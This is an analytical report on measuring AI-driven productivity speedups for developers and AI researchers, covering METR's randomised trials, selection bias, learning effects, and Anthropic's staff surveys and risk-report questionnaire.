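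The most important criticism of the trial now is that its tools are out of date. Developers did most of the work in February and March 2025, and none of them had adopted command-line coding agents such as Claude Code. METR later ran an agent on a small set of the trial's tasks, and its code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed manual review (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). Better models could close that gap. METR has since found some evidence of speedups with late-2025 tools, though it considers those data unreliable, and it thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. The 0.84x figure describes early 2025 and is not a sound estimate of AI's effect on developers today.

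### How far the result applies to AI research

METR preferred projects relevant to AI research but did not require them. Of the 246 tasks, 40 came from four machine-learning libraries, including GPT-NeoX, software for training large language models. One participant, Quentin Anthony, whom the newsletter Engineering Enablement interviewed, works on training AI models. The sample therefore overlaps with AI development, but 40 tasks are too few to analyse separately. The confidence interval for those tasks alone would be about two and a half times as wide on the log scale as the one for the whole trial, and it would include both a large speedup and a large slowdown.

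Much of the code that AI researchers write is short, new and disposable. Newman gives the example of coding a small training experiment, which he thinks suits AI tools better than a mature codebase does. Such a script doesn't have to be maintained for ten years or satisfy a strict reviewer. If he is right, AI researchers in early 2025 probably got more help with their code than the maintainers did.

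But AI companies also have large shared codebases, with conventions that experienced staff know and a model may miss. Work on those codebases is probably more like the work in the trial. The right figure for a whole company would depend on how its staff divide their time between the two kinds of code, and on everything they do besides coding.

An AI company could avoid much of this guesswork by running the same procedure on its own researchers, and METR considers the method promising as an early warning of automated AI research. But unlike a bug fix, which is finished when a reviewer accepts it, an experiment has no clear endpoint. A researcher may drop an idea after one bad result or pursue it for a week, and having AI may affect that choice. The company would therefore have to define tasks that end at a fixed point, such as a finished training script or a completed set of measurements.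 It would also have to decide whether to count the hours spent waiting for an experiment to run.

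## When developers refuse to work without AI

A company that copied METR's procedure would also need staff willing to do about half of their tasks without AI. METR struggled to find such people for its second trial, which began in August 2025 with a larger group and newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial's data are an unreliable measure of how much AI was helping, and lists six other ways to measure it.

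### The second trial

METR again randomised tasks that developers chose from their own open-source projects. The 57 participants had a median of ten years' experience. Ten had taken part in the first trial, and METR recruited the other 47 from a more varied set of projects, including newer and smaller ones. The participants supplied data on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. METR paid them $50 an hour, a third of the earlier rate.

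| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 returning developers | -18% | -38% to +9% | 1.22x (0.92x to 1.61x) |
| 47 new recruits | -4% | -15% to +9% | 1.04x (0.92x to 1.18x) |

Both intervals include 1x. Taken at face value, the fairly narrow interval for the new recruits would mean that AI made them at most 1.18 times as fast. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warns against the opposite mistake of citing the study as proof of an 18% productivity boost. That figure comes from 10 of the 57 developers, and METR regards the data as only very weak evidence of how much speedups have grown since early 2025.

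### What the data left out

The main problem was selection bias, a systematic difference between the people or tasks in a study and those outside it. More developers than before told METR that they would not want to do half of their work without AI, even when METR paid them to work on tasks of their own choosing. The trial therefore lacked the people who expected the most from AI.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. At $50 an hour, such a task would have paid $100 with AI and $1,000 without it, so even ten times the pay didn't persuade this developer to risk being randomly assigned to work without AI. METR thinks that higher expectations of AI were the main reason for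 the extra selection, but that the pay cut probably contributed.

Some developers also submitted tasks and then didn't finish them when they had to work without AI. One completed none of their no-AI tasks. In the first trial, developers left tasks unfinished about equally often with and without AI, which adds little bias. If developers mostly abandon the no-AI tasks that turn out to be hard, the ones that remain are easier than average and AI looks less useful than it is. METR's regression adjusts for the difficulty developers forecast, but not for difficulty they discover partway through.

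Agents also made tasks harder to time, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran. Suppose two tasks would each take 100 minutes by hand. With an agent, each needs 20 minutes of the developer's attention, after which the agent works alone for an hour. If the developer starts the second task as soon as the first agent is running, both tasks are finished after 100 minutes. Timing each task from start to finish gives 80 minutes apiece, a speedup of 1.25x. Using the 100 minutes that passed in total gives 2x, and counting only the developer's 40 minutes of attention gives 5x.

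Developers also told METR that the quality of their finished work sometimes differed depending on whether they could use AI, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. In those cases, the times being compared are for slightly different products. METR judged the unfinished tasks, the timing and the differences in quality to be less serious problems than the missing people and tasks.

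### How large the bias could be

Suppose a developer has 100 hours of work, measured by how long it would take without AI. Of this, 70 hours enter the trial and AI speeds them up by 1.05x. The developer withholds the other 30 hours, which AI speeds up by 4x. With AI, all of the work takes

70 ÷ 1.05 + 30 ÷ 4 = 66.7 + 7.5 = 74.2 hours.

The true speedup is 100 ÷ 74.2, or about 1.35x, but the trial's estimate is 1.05x. A larger trial would still give 1.05x, with a narrower interval, because it would be missing the same kind of hours.

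The true speedup depends heavily on how much work is missing. Even if AI finished the 30 withheld hours instantly, the speedup would be only 1.5x. If the developer withheld 50 hours of work that AI speeds up by 4x, it would be 1.66x. The speedup also depends on how the hours are counted. If the 70 and 30 were hours worked with AI, the work would have taken 70 × 1.05 + 30 × 4 = 193.5 hours by hand, and the speedup on these new tasks would be about 1.9x.

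METR's survey doesn't show what share of the work is missing, because the 30% to 50% figure counts developers who withheld some work, not the amount they withheld. METR believes the selection affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But it also thinks the missing people include the most active users of AI. Staff at AI companies are probably more like those people than like the developers who stayed.

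For selection to have this effect, AI must help with some tasks more than others, and developers must be able to tell which. TFD (2026), an independent analyst, tested this on METR's published data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. AI cut task time by about 6% over the whole sample. It cut time by 12% on tasks where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. TFD also estimated the effect for each developer separately, and the largest was a 25% reduction.

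TFD also makes a rough adjustment for the missing data. It assumes that half of the tasks and half of the developers are missing, and that these resemble the most favourable ones in the sample. This gives a time saving of about 20%, or a 1.25x speedup. TFD doesn't offer this as a best guess, since the data contain nothing about the missing tasks, and says that its choices, including the one-hour cut-off, deliberately lean towards large effects. Even so, 1.25x is not an upper limit, because the adjustment doesn't account for much larger speedups, such as the 10x from cutting a 20-hour task to 2 hours.

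Refusing to work without AI doesn't prove a large speedup. Kwa treats it as evidence against the idea that AI barely helps, but most participants in METR's first trial kept using their AI tool after a study in which it had slowed them down. One developer in the second trial compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, a comparison that describes effort at least as much as time. AI may make some of the withheld tasks pleasant but only slightly faster. Developers' forecasts are better evidence than their refusals, because AI did save more time where they expected it to. METR's conclusion that its estimate is likely a lower bound is therefore reasonable, but the data can't show how far above it the true figure lies.

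### Six other designs

Bowley doesn't see how anyone could now run an effective controlled experiment, because everyone uses AI. Three of METR's six alternatives are meant to keep a comparison with people working without AI.

One option is a shorter and more intensive trial, possibly with higher pay, so that more people accept the no-AI condition and stick to it. If the 800 tasks in the second trial had taken two hours each, paying $150 an hour instead of $50 would have added $160,000 to the cost. A short trial also can't include projects that last weeks. Researchers at AI companies would want much more to give up AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a survey that asked the company's researchers what they would trade to keep coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. The questions were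 hypothetical, but the answers suggest that few research teams would volunteer for a long spell without agents.

Another option is to randomise people, so that each participant uses AI for everything or for nothing. Nobody then has a reason to withhold particular tasks. METR expects this design to worsen the selection of developers, since someone who dislikes giving up AI for half their tasks will dislike giving it up for all of them. It would also make the estimate less precise. Suppose METR split 57 developers into groups of 28 and 29, and their typical times for the same work varied with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale. The standard error would be 0.5 × √(1/28 + 1/29), or about 0.13, even if each developer's own average were known perfectly. If AI had no effect, the estimate could easily fall anywhere between 0.77x and 1.30x.

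People also drop out of studies that ask them to stop using AI. iProfesional's *Un experimento sin ChatGPT midió menos soledad* describes a 2026 preprint on loneliness, for which researchers paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one. A fifth of them dropped out, with 86% of the 14-day group finishing and 74% of the one-day group. Of those who finished the 14 days, 81% complied. These volunteers had agreed to abstain, and most professional developers would have more to lose by abstaining. Some companies have given randomly chosen staff access to AI in their normal jobs, but according to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), some of these field experiments found a significant increase in merged pull requests and others found no significant change.

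When the organisers assign fixed tasks, everyone does the same work, with or without AI. Participants can't withhold tasks, though they can still decline to take part. But fixed tasks are less realistic, as with the web server in the Copilot trial. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* notes that studies in which developers brought their own work were more realistic but had as few as 16 or 19 participants.

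METR's remaining alternatives don't use a no-AI group. Observational data, the records that people leave as they work, are easy to collect and cover a very wide range of work. But people choose whether and when to use AI, and their output may differ for other reasons. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) partly addresses this by using tool records to find when each developer adopted AI and comparing that developer's work before and after. This controls for fixed differences between people, but not for anything else that changed at the same time.

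The measured speedup can also depend on which output an analyst counts. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports a study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard that covered more than 700,000 employees at over 700 software companies. After companies introduced agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but the rate at which staff closed tracked tasks and features did not change significantly. Merging a pull request took 49% longer. An analyst could therefore calculate a multiplier of 1.3x from lines of code or 1x from closed tasks and features.

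According to METR, the most severe problem with questionnaires is that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of coding assistants, also found that perception-based results were more positive than objective ones. Evaluations of agents don't require developers to work without AI, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities they test are getting harder to measure.

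### Comparing one model with another

METR has since tried a version of the fixed-task design in which nobody works without AI. Its pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8x.

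The pilot avoids several of the second trial's problems. No participant has to give up AI, nobody can withhold a task, and the organisers time only human work. Because they fix the hours and measure the quality of the result, they don't need to decide when the research is finished. But the pilot covers a single task with a clear numerical score, and METR published it as an unpolished note that had less review than its research posts. METR's *Notas de investigación*, the Spanish version of its list of research notes, lists no other productivity trial between the February update and the end of November 2026.

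The 1.8x also compares Fable 5 with an older model instead of with no AI, so it has to be multiplied by the older model's own speedup to give a research speedup multiplier. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast on this script as they would be without AI, Fable 5 would make them 1.5 × 1.8 = 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6's speedup is known only to be between 1x and 2x, Fable 5's is between 1.8x and 3.6x. Researchers still have to measure the older model's speedup against people working without AI, which is easiest while the available models are weak enough that people will agree to work without them.

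### A method that weakens as AI improves

METR expects the selection effects to grow as AI becomes more capable and developers' expectations rise. In the invented example below, a developer has three kinds of work, each taking 10 hours without AI. The developer stops submitting a kind of work once AI speeds it up by more than 3x.

| Year | Speedup on each kind of work | Speedup in the trial | True speedup |
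|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1x, 1.5x, 2.5x | 1.45x | 1.45x |
| 2 | 1.2x, 2x, 5x | 1.5x | 1.96x |
| 3 | 1.5x, 4x, 10x | 1.5x | 2.95x |

The trial is accurate in the first year. After that, the work that AI helps most with drops out of the sample, so the measured speedup stays at 1.5x while the true one rises to almost 3x. If the threshold for a pause were 2x, the trial would not show that the speedup had passed it.

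Organisers could reduce this risk by asking participants to list the tasks they withhold and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The forecasts would be biased, but they would show how much work was missing and let organisers calculate the true speedup under different assumptions about that work. Organisers could also vary the pay to find how much it takes to get people to work without AI. A rise in that amount would be a warning, but it couldn't be converted directly into a speedup multiplier because part of it would compensate for tedium.

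Evaluators already rely heavily on evidence other than controlled trials. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists the evidence for METR's assessment of Anthropic between August and October 2026: data on model performance, training compute and staffing, along with employee surveys and about 15 interviews. The list includes no controlled trial.

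## Learning effects that distort a measured speedup

Even if every developer took part and submitted every task, a trial's measured speedup could change from year to year with the same AI model. Users get better at working with the model, and teams reorganise their work around it. Both make work faster, but the gains stop growing once there is nothing left to learn or reorganise. People who seldom work without the model may also become slower without it, which raises the measured speedup without making any work faster.

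### Hours of practice in the first trial

More than half of the developers in METR's early-2025 trial had never used Cursor before. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, suggested that the trial mainly showed how steep the learning curve is. On this view, developers lost time fitting an unfamiliar tool into established habits.

Becker and colleagues looked for a learning curve. AI slowed developers who had used Cursor before the trial about as much as those who hadn't. Excluding up to the first eight AI-allowed tasks from each developer barely changed the result. When the researchers grouped tasks by the developer's hours of Cursor use at the time, they found no clear improvement up to 50 hours. Past 50 hours, AI saved roughly 25% of the time, but only one developer had that much experience. Participants averaged fewer than nine AI-allowed tasks each, so this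 estimate depends on very few tasks.

After the paper came out, a second developer said they had misreported their experience with Cursor and had used it for more than 100 hours before the trial began. AI had slowed this developer down. Adding their tasks to the group with over 50 hours of Cursor use changes the group's estimated time saving from 25% to about zero.

In a reply that Willison published, Nate Rush, one of the trial's authors, pointed out that earlier studies had found speedups among developers with similar or less experience of their tools, so inexperience doesn't explain why this trial came out differently. Before they saw the result, outside reviewers had regarded prompting language models as the skill that mattered, and over 90% of the participants had reasonable experience of it. Rush accepted that some skills may take hundreds of hours to pick up, and said that the trial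 doesn't address this. Fifty hours is little more than a week of full-time work, so the trial is some evidence against a short learning curve but almost none against a long one.

### A dip before the gain

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) describe a slow start of this kind for whole economies in *The Productivity J-Curve*. General-purpose technologies, such as computers, need large complementary investments, for example in retraining staff or redesigning a process, and national accounts measure these poorly. While firms are investing, the statistics include the hours worked but not what those hours produce, so productivity growth looks too low. Growth later looks too high, because the investments raise output without appearing as an input. After correcting for this in computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put US productivity 15.9% above the official measure at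 the end of 2017. They found that the effect of AI-related investments was small at that time but growing.

A measured speedup can rise as people learn to use AI, even if the model stays the same. Suppose AI lets a developer work 1.5 times as fast, but for the first three months she spends 10 hours of each 40-hour week writing instructions for agents and building automated tests. In the remaining 30 hours, she finishes work that would once have taken 45, so her measured speedup for the whole week is 45 ÷ 40, or 1.13x. Once the preparation is done, it lets her work at 2x for all 40 hours, and her measured speedup rises to 2x.

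A trial that times individual tasks would measure speedups of 1.5x and then 2x, because it leaves out the hours of preparation. It could also understate the tool's usefulness, because better tests help anyone who works on the code and so may shorten the no-AI tasks too.

### Ten months under a mandate

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* studies a company going through this kind of adjustment. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to double their monthly merged pull requests within a year. The paper uses company records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

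Little changed at the date of the mandate. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and then kept growing. The estimated effect was 1.51x after three months, 1.55x after six and 1.99x after nine. The main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is lower, at 1.46x for the amount of AI use in April 2026. Most of that gain came with accumulated use, and less than a third at adoption. Two statistical methods designed for staggered adoption gave average effects of 1.14x and 1.18x, neither significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

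Gains that grow with accumulated use may come from better models as well as from learning. Three new Claude models came out during the study, in September 2025, November 2025 and February 2026, and the company's records don't show which model a developer was using. The researchers estimated the effect of each release and, as a check, of an invented release in August 2025. The invented release seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones, so they concluded that they couldn't separate the effect of better models from that of more practice.

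Practice alone may not explain the gain, which hardly grew between the third and sixth months and then rose sharply by the ninth. Practice would more likely bring the biggest improvements early. The last two releases may have contributed, since most developers began using Claude Code in the wave that followed the mandate, so their later months fell in early 2026, soon after those releases. More spending may also have contributed, since the average developer's monthly bill for Claude Code rose from $42 in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

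Higher output can also raise measured AI use, because productive developers accumulate AI-written code faster. The same problem affects a study by Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), which compared each of 16,223 Microsoft engineers' own work across different weeks. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* reports that the study found about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when an engineer used AI most. Those may have been the weeks when the engineer had the most coding to do.

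The company also changed how it reviewed code. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The researchers deliberately count such changes as part of the effect of adopting AI. This is reasonable for a company deciding whether to adopt AI, but it means the multiplier reflects a new review process as well as a new tool. Reverted changes did not become more common, which is some evidence that quality didn't fall sharply, but the revert rate would not reveal slower damage to the code.

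The company set no limits on spending and had many new repositories, so the researchers treat their figures as an upper bound on what is typical. AI adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022. The 12% increase in older repositories could be due to chance.

### Losing practice at working without AI

In his reply to Willison, Rush also said that developers with a lot of AI experience might become worse at programming without it, in which case a trial would show a larger speedup even though AI had become no more useful. "It's just plain hard to figure out what the right baseline should be," he wrote. Becker and colleagues gave the same warning about their result for the most experienced Cursor user.

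Suppose a task takes 10 hours without AI and 8 with it, a speedup of 1.25x. A year later, the same person is out of practice and needs 12 hours without AI, but still 8 with it. The measured speedup is now 1.5x, even though the work gets done no sooner. The 1.5x correctly measures how much the person would lose if the tools disappeared tomorrow, but research is still only 1.25x faster than it would have been if nobody had adopted AI. A pause threshold of 1.5x would therefore produce a false alarm.

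There is little evidence about how much skill developers lose by relying on AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* cites research suggesting that sustained reliance on AI can erode the ability to evaluate and debug its output, but does not measure the loss. Ten developers did tasks without AI in both of METR's trials, so its published data might allow a rough check of whether those tasks took longer, relative to forecast, in the second trial. The check would not work if the developers' forecasts had changed along with their skills.

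Comparing the same people before and after they adopt AI largely avoids this problem, because their baseline was measured before they could get out of practice at working without it.

### What a 1.45-fold rise could mean

METR's first trial gave a speedup of 0.84x, and the returning developers in its second gave 1.22x, a 1.45-fold rise in the multiplier.

Suppose this rise came only from better models and better users. The table splits it between the two in three different ways. For each split, it shows what the speedup would be after another equally large improvement in models if users had nothing more to learn.

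| Share of the rise due to better models | Factor from models | Factor from users | Speedup after the next improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.45 | 1.00 | 1.77x |
| Half | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.47x |
| None | 1.00 | 1.45 | 1.22x |

(The half is on the log scale, so the two factors multiply to 1.45.)

Only the part of the rise that came from better models is relevant to self-acceleration. If users' learning accounts for all of the 1.45, the rise doesn't show whether newer models speed up research more than older ones did. The gain in speed would still be real, and it could happen again if each new kind of tool takes months to learn. If learning accounts for none of the 1.45, the next improvement would bring the speedup most of the way to a threshold of 2x.

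Better models could also account for more than the whole rise. Suppose the new models would have given a factor of 1.6 to people who knew how to use them, but the developers were still learning to work with agents. The user factor would then be 1.45 ÷ 1.6, or 0.91, and the trial would understate what the models could do. A threshold based on the trial could miss an acceleration that would appear once developers learned to use the agents.

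The 1.45 figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.05 to 2.0 if the chance errors in the two trials are independent. The figure also compares all 16 original developers with the 10 who came back, who may have differed from the rest in how much AI helped them. Selection problems in the second trial add a further bias that the interval doesn't include.

### Separating better models from better users

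One way to separate the two is to keep an older model as a comparison arm. The organisers would randomly assign each participant's tasks to no AI, the old model or the new one, then repeat the trial later with comparable tasks. The times below are invented and are for tasks of the same difficulty.

| Condition | Hours in year 1 | Hours in year 2 | What the change shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10.0 | 11.0 | Lost practice: 1.10 |
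| Old model | 11.9 | 10.5 | Better users: 1.13 |
| New model | – | 9.0 | Better model, against the old one: 1.17 |

The speedup rises from 0.84x to 1.22x, as in METR's trials, but the better model contributes a factor of only 1.17. The rest comes from users who have learned to work with AI and lost some of their skill at working without it. With no old-model arm, the organisers would see only that tasks took 10.0 hours without AI and 11.9 with it in the first trial, then 11.0 and 9.0 in the second. They could not separate the effect of the better model from the changes in its users.

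This design needs someone to keep the old model and its tools running. People may also lose the habits that suited the old model. A developer who has learned to hand whole tasks to an agent might do badly with a 2025 model that needed constant supervision, which would make the new model look better than it is. But participants in METR's later pilot on a fine-tuning script agreed to work with an older model for eight hours, so volunteers should be easier to find than for a no-AI condition.

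Organisers can also report results by hours of use, as Becker and colleagues did, but the hours have to vary for reasons unrelated to the developer, because people who choose to use AI heavily differ from those who don't. If a company instead gave its staff access on randomly chosen dates, then on a given day some would have 20 hours of practice and others 200, all with the same model. The difference between their speedups would show the effect of practice. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* recommends staggered rollouts for this reason. It says that records of which model each developer used would probably not have been enough to separate the effect of practice from that of newer models, because developers took up each new model over months in which they were also using AI more.

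A third approach is to recruit people with the same small amount of experience for every trial. Because practice stays constant, a rise in their speedup points to better models. Comparing them with an experienced group tested at the same time shows what practice adds. The 47 new recruits in METR's second trial can't serve this purpose. Their speedup was lower than the returning developers', but the two groups also worked on different kinds of project, so the gap can't be confidently attributed to prior participation. The gap is also only about one standard error, so chance could easily explain it.

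Study participants with little AI experience are also getting harder to find. In a 2026 survey by the programming site Stack Overflow, more than 70% of developers said they used AI every day. The rest are unlikely to resemble the staff of an AI company.

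## Asking researchers how much faster they are

Surveys are the easiest way to estimate the speedup inside an AI company, because nobody has to work without AI. Anthropic has surveyed its staff repeatedly since August 2025, and the speedup staff reported rose from 1.5x to about 12x over fourteen months.

### Anthropic's staff surveys

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the August survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, who were recruited through internal channels and direct outreach. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work and that it made them 50% more productive, and 14% of them reported a gain of more than 100%. They recalled using Claude in 28% of their daily work a year earlier, with a 20% productivity gain.

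Anthropic thought the 50% gain its staff reported roughly matched a 67% rise in merged pull requests per engineer per day after its engineers adopted Claude Code. That is a loose check, since people can split one change into several pull requests. Staff also estimated that they wouldn't have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. If Claude helped with 59% of their work, about 16% of everything they did was new work, such as documentation, data dashboards and exploratory experiments. Extra work like this, known as Cadillac tasks, inflates estimates of the speed gain.

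The later figures come from system cards and informal polls.

| Date | Respondents | Model | Reported speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 1.5x on average |
| November 2025 | Fewer than 20 heavy users | Opus 4.5 | Median 2x, mean above 3x |
| February 2026 | 16 staff | Opus 4.6 | Median 2x, mean 2.5x, range 1.3x to 8x |
| March 2026 | About 130 staff | Mythos Preview | About 4x |
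| Mid-2026 | Informal Slack polls | Mythos 5 | About 6x |
| October 2026 | Informal Slack polls | Best unreleased model | About 12x |

The mean for Opus 4.6 is lower than the mean for the older Opus 4.5, probably because of who answered and how few they were. Sixteen staff members estimated their gains from Opus 4.6 at 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. If only one person answered 700%, the other 15 averaged about 115%, and that one answer raised the mean speedup from about 2.15x to 2.52x. In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated on a podcast that coding models gave a total speedup of 15% to 20%. His estimate needn't conflict with the survey, because he was describing the company and the staff were describing their own work.

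The Decoder reports the 4x figure as a median, while Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives it as a geometric mean, which is less affected by a few very large answers than an ordinary mean. Todd also notes that the survey leaned towards heavy users of AI.

In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it took the figure seriously and found it consistent with the company's own experience. Greenblatt objected that the company hadn't explained what it meant by productivity or how far it believed the number. His own low-confidence guess was a serial labor acceleration of about 1.55x. Anthropic then published more about the survey and how to interpret it in the system card for Opus 4.7, and Greenblatt welcomed the added information. By June, according to The Decoder, the company thought the true gain was somewhat lower than 4x, citing METR's research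 on how developers overestimate the help they get from AI. Even if workers were 4x as productive, AI progress would speed up by less than that.

The figures for Mythos 5 and the unreleased model come from METR's investigation at Anthropic. The Indian Express reports that staff using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) instead describes 12x as the top of the range. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and because a gain in individual productivity is not the same as an acceleration of the whole company.

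### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR ran its own survey of 349 people, mostly from outside the large AI companies. They included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. METR found them through GitHub, university directories, its own networks and X. Although it paid most participants, only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, so those who answered may have had unusually strong views about AI.

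The medians were 3x for speed and 1.4x to 2x for the three questions about value. Those three asked how many months last month's work would have taken without AI; how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement; and what fraction of the value the respondent would have delivered without AI.

METR could compare each person's answers to these questions. Someone who would have needed two months should also say that they would have delivered about half the value, but the answers to those two questions differed noticeably. METR also expected larger numbers for copies than for months, because people in a group have to coordinate, but this pattern did not clearly appear. Respondents may therefore not have distinguished between faster staff and more staff, a difference that matters a great deal for research.

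METR scored every response for signs of careless answering, such as a working week that added up to 150% or more, or a loss of speed combined with a gain in value. It removed 10 of the 359 responses, and about a third had no flags at all. Answers to the value questions were moderately correlated with each other. But a respondent who overestimates every answer by the same factor would pass these checks, and METR acknowledges that it can do little to test whether perceptions match reality.

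The median answers to METR's question about value were 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and a forecast of 2.5x for March 2027. Developers in METR's first trial expected a speedup close to the March 2025 figure at about that time (24% less time, or 1.32x), but their measured speedup was 0.84x, a slowdown. If the survey respondents resembled those developers, they would have made the same error when recalling March 2025 a year later.

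METR's staff reported smaller value gains than any other subgroup. METR leans weakly towards thinking that its staff know about the perception gap and have adjusted their answers closer to the truth. But they may have adjusted too far, or their work may suit AI less well.

METR also looked closely at the seven people who put their gain at 10x or more on at least two of the value questions. It could see public results of the work in only two cases, and was confident that both people were overstating their gain. It doubted another two claims because the respondents' descriptions didn't fit its own sense of what agents could do. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought this was better described as more output than as more value. It had too little information about the last two. METR didn't confirm any of the seven claims, but useful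 work inside a company often isn't public.

### Why self-reports mislead

People asked how much faster AI makes them tend to think of the tasks it has sped up most. Suppose a programmer used to spend 10 hours of a 40-hour week debugging and now spends one. She may say that AI has made her 10 times as fast. If nothing else has changed, her old week's work now takes 31 hours, a speedup of about 1.3x. This mistake is easiest to make when a model is new, before people have noticed which parts of the job now limit their speed.

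A vague question also has several right answers. The researcher in the earlier example, whose analyses AI sped up fourfold, could truthfully report 4x for her analyses, 2.5x for her current tasks, 2x for the value of her work or 1.6x for her old tasks. If a company asks its researchers only how much more productive they are, the average of their answers will mix these quantities in unknown proportions. METR guesses that Anthropic's respondents think about their current tasks, which would make their answers too high.

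Survey results also depend on who answers. In METR's survey, people who used AI more and had more experience with it reported larger gains. They may well be right about their own work, but their answers don't describe everyone else's. At a company of 1,000 people, 100 heavy users might get a speedup of 4x while everyone else gets 1.5x. If heavy users give 70 of the 130 answers to a poll, the median answer is 4x, even though nine in ten staff get 1.5x.

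Staff at an AI company have reasons to want a high number, since they build the models and their employer sells them. But they could also feel encouraged to give a low number if a high one might mean that a model needs stricter safeguards. METR raised this problem in its review of a survey of 16 Anthropic staff.

### Sixteen answers in a risk report

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. Most of its tests of autonomous work had become too easy for the model, so it relied mainly on asking 16 staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The question was not about how much the model sped up their work.

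METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* finds several faults in how Anthropic asked the question. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. A respondent who thought the chance was 1% had to choose the same option as one who thought it was 49%, so the answers couldn't show that the risk was very low. METR rated this a significant issue and the small sample a minor one.

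The questionnaire's wording was also leading. Staff read at the start that Anthropic would use the questionnaire as a main input in "ruling out or in" ASL-4, the company's next safety level, for AI research. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought both could plausibly lead staff to understate what the model could do.

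Five of the 16 participants initially chose something other than "unlikely", and Anthropic contacted those five about their answers. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It also reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Following up only on answers that implied more risk can still bias a result, because people may find it harder to stand by such an answer in a conversation than on a form.

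One of the five never answered the question directly, and METR criticised Anthropic for counting the missing answer as a negative one. After the follow-up, 15 people had put the chance below 50% and one had not answered. METR expected Anthropic to correct the summary in a revised report.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but mostly for other reasons, including its own tests of the model and months of public use without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

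### Subtracting the 2025 perception gap

METR also doubted the survey because of the perception gap in its own first trial. If people overestimate by a known amount, one could try subtracting that amount from every self-report, but the several ways of doing so give very different results.

In that trial, the developers reported a speedup of 1.25x, but METR measured 0.84x. The gap is 39 percentage points in time taken, a factor of about 1.5, or a difference of 0.41 between the multipliers. Using any of the three as a correction turns 1.25x into 0.84x, and the table applies each to later reports from Anthropic.

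| Reported speedup | Add 39 points to the time ratio | Divide by the factor (1.49) | Subtract 0.41 from the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x (Opus 4.6) | 1.1x | 1.3x | 1.6x |
| 4x (Mythos Preview) | 1.6x | 2.7x | 3.6x |
| 12x (best internal model) | 2.1x | 8.1x | 11.6x |

The trial gives only one pair of numbers, which isn't enough to determine which correction is right. Correcting in percentage points caps the speedup at 2.6x, because even if AI did all of someone's work instantly, the time ratio would be corrected from 0 to 0.39. Subtracting 0.41 from the multiplier hardly changes large reported speedups. Dividing by a factor seems the most reasonable of the three, and METR thinks it plausible that people's errors are multiplicative, but there is no evidence that the factor is still 1.5.

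Other estimates don't settle which way of correcting the 4x is right. Correcting it in percentage points gives almost exactly Greenblatt's guess of 1.55x. Dividing it by 1.49 gives 2.7x, close to the 2.8x that Kwa derived from merged code without using self-reports. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

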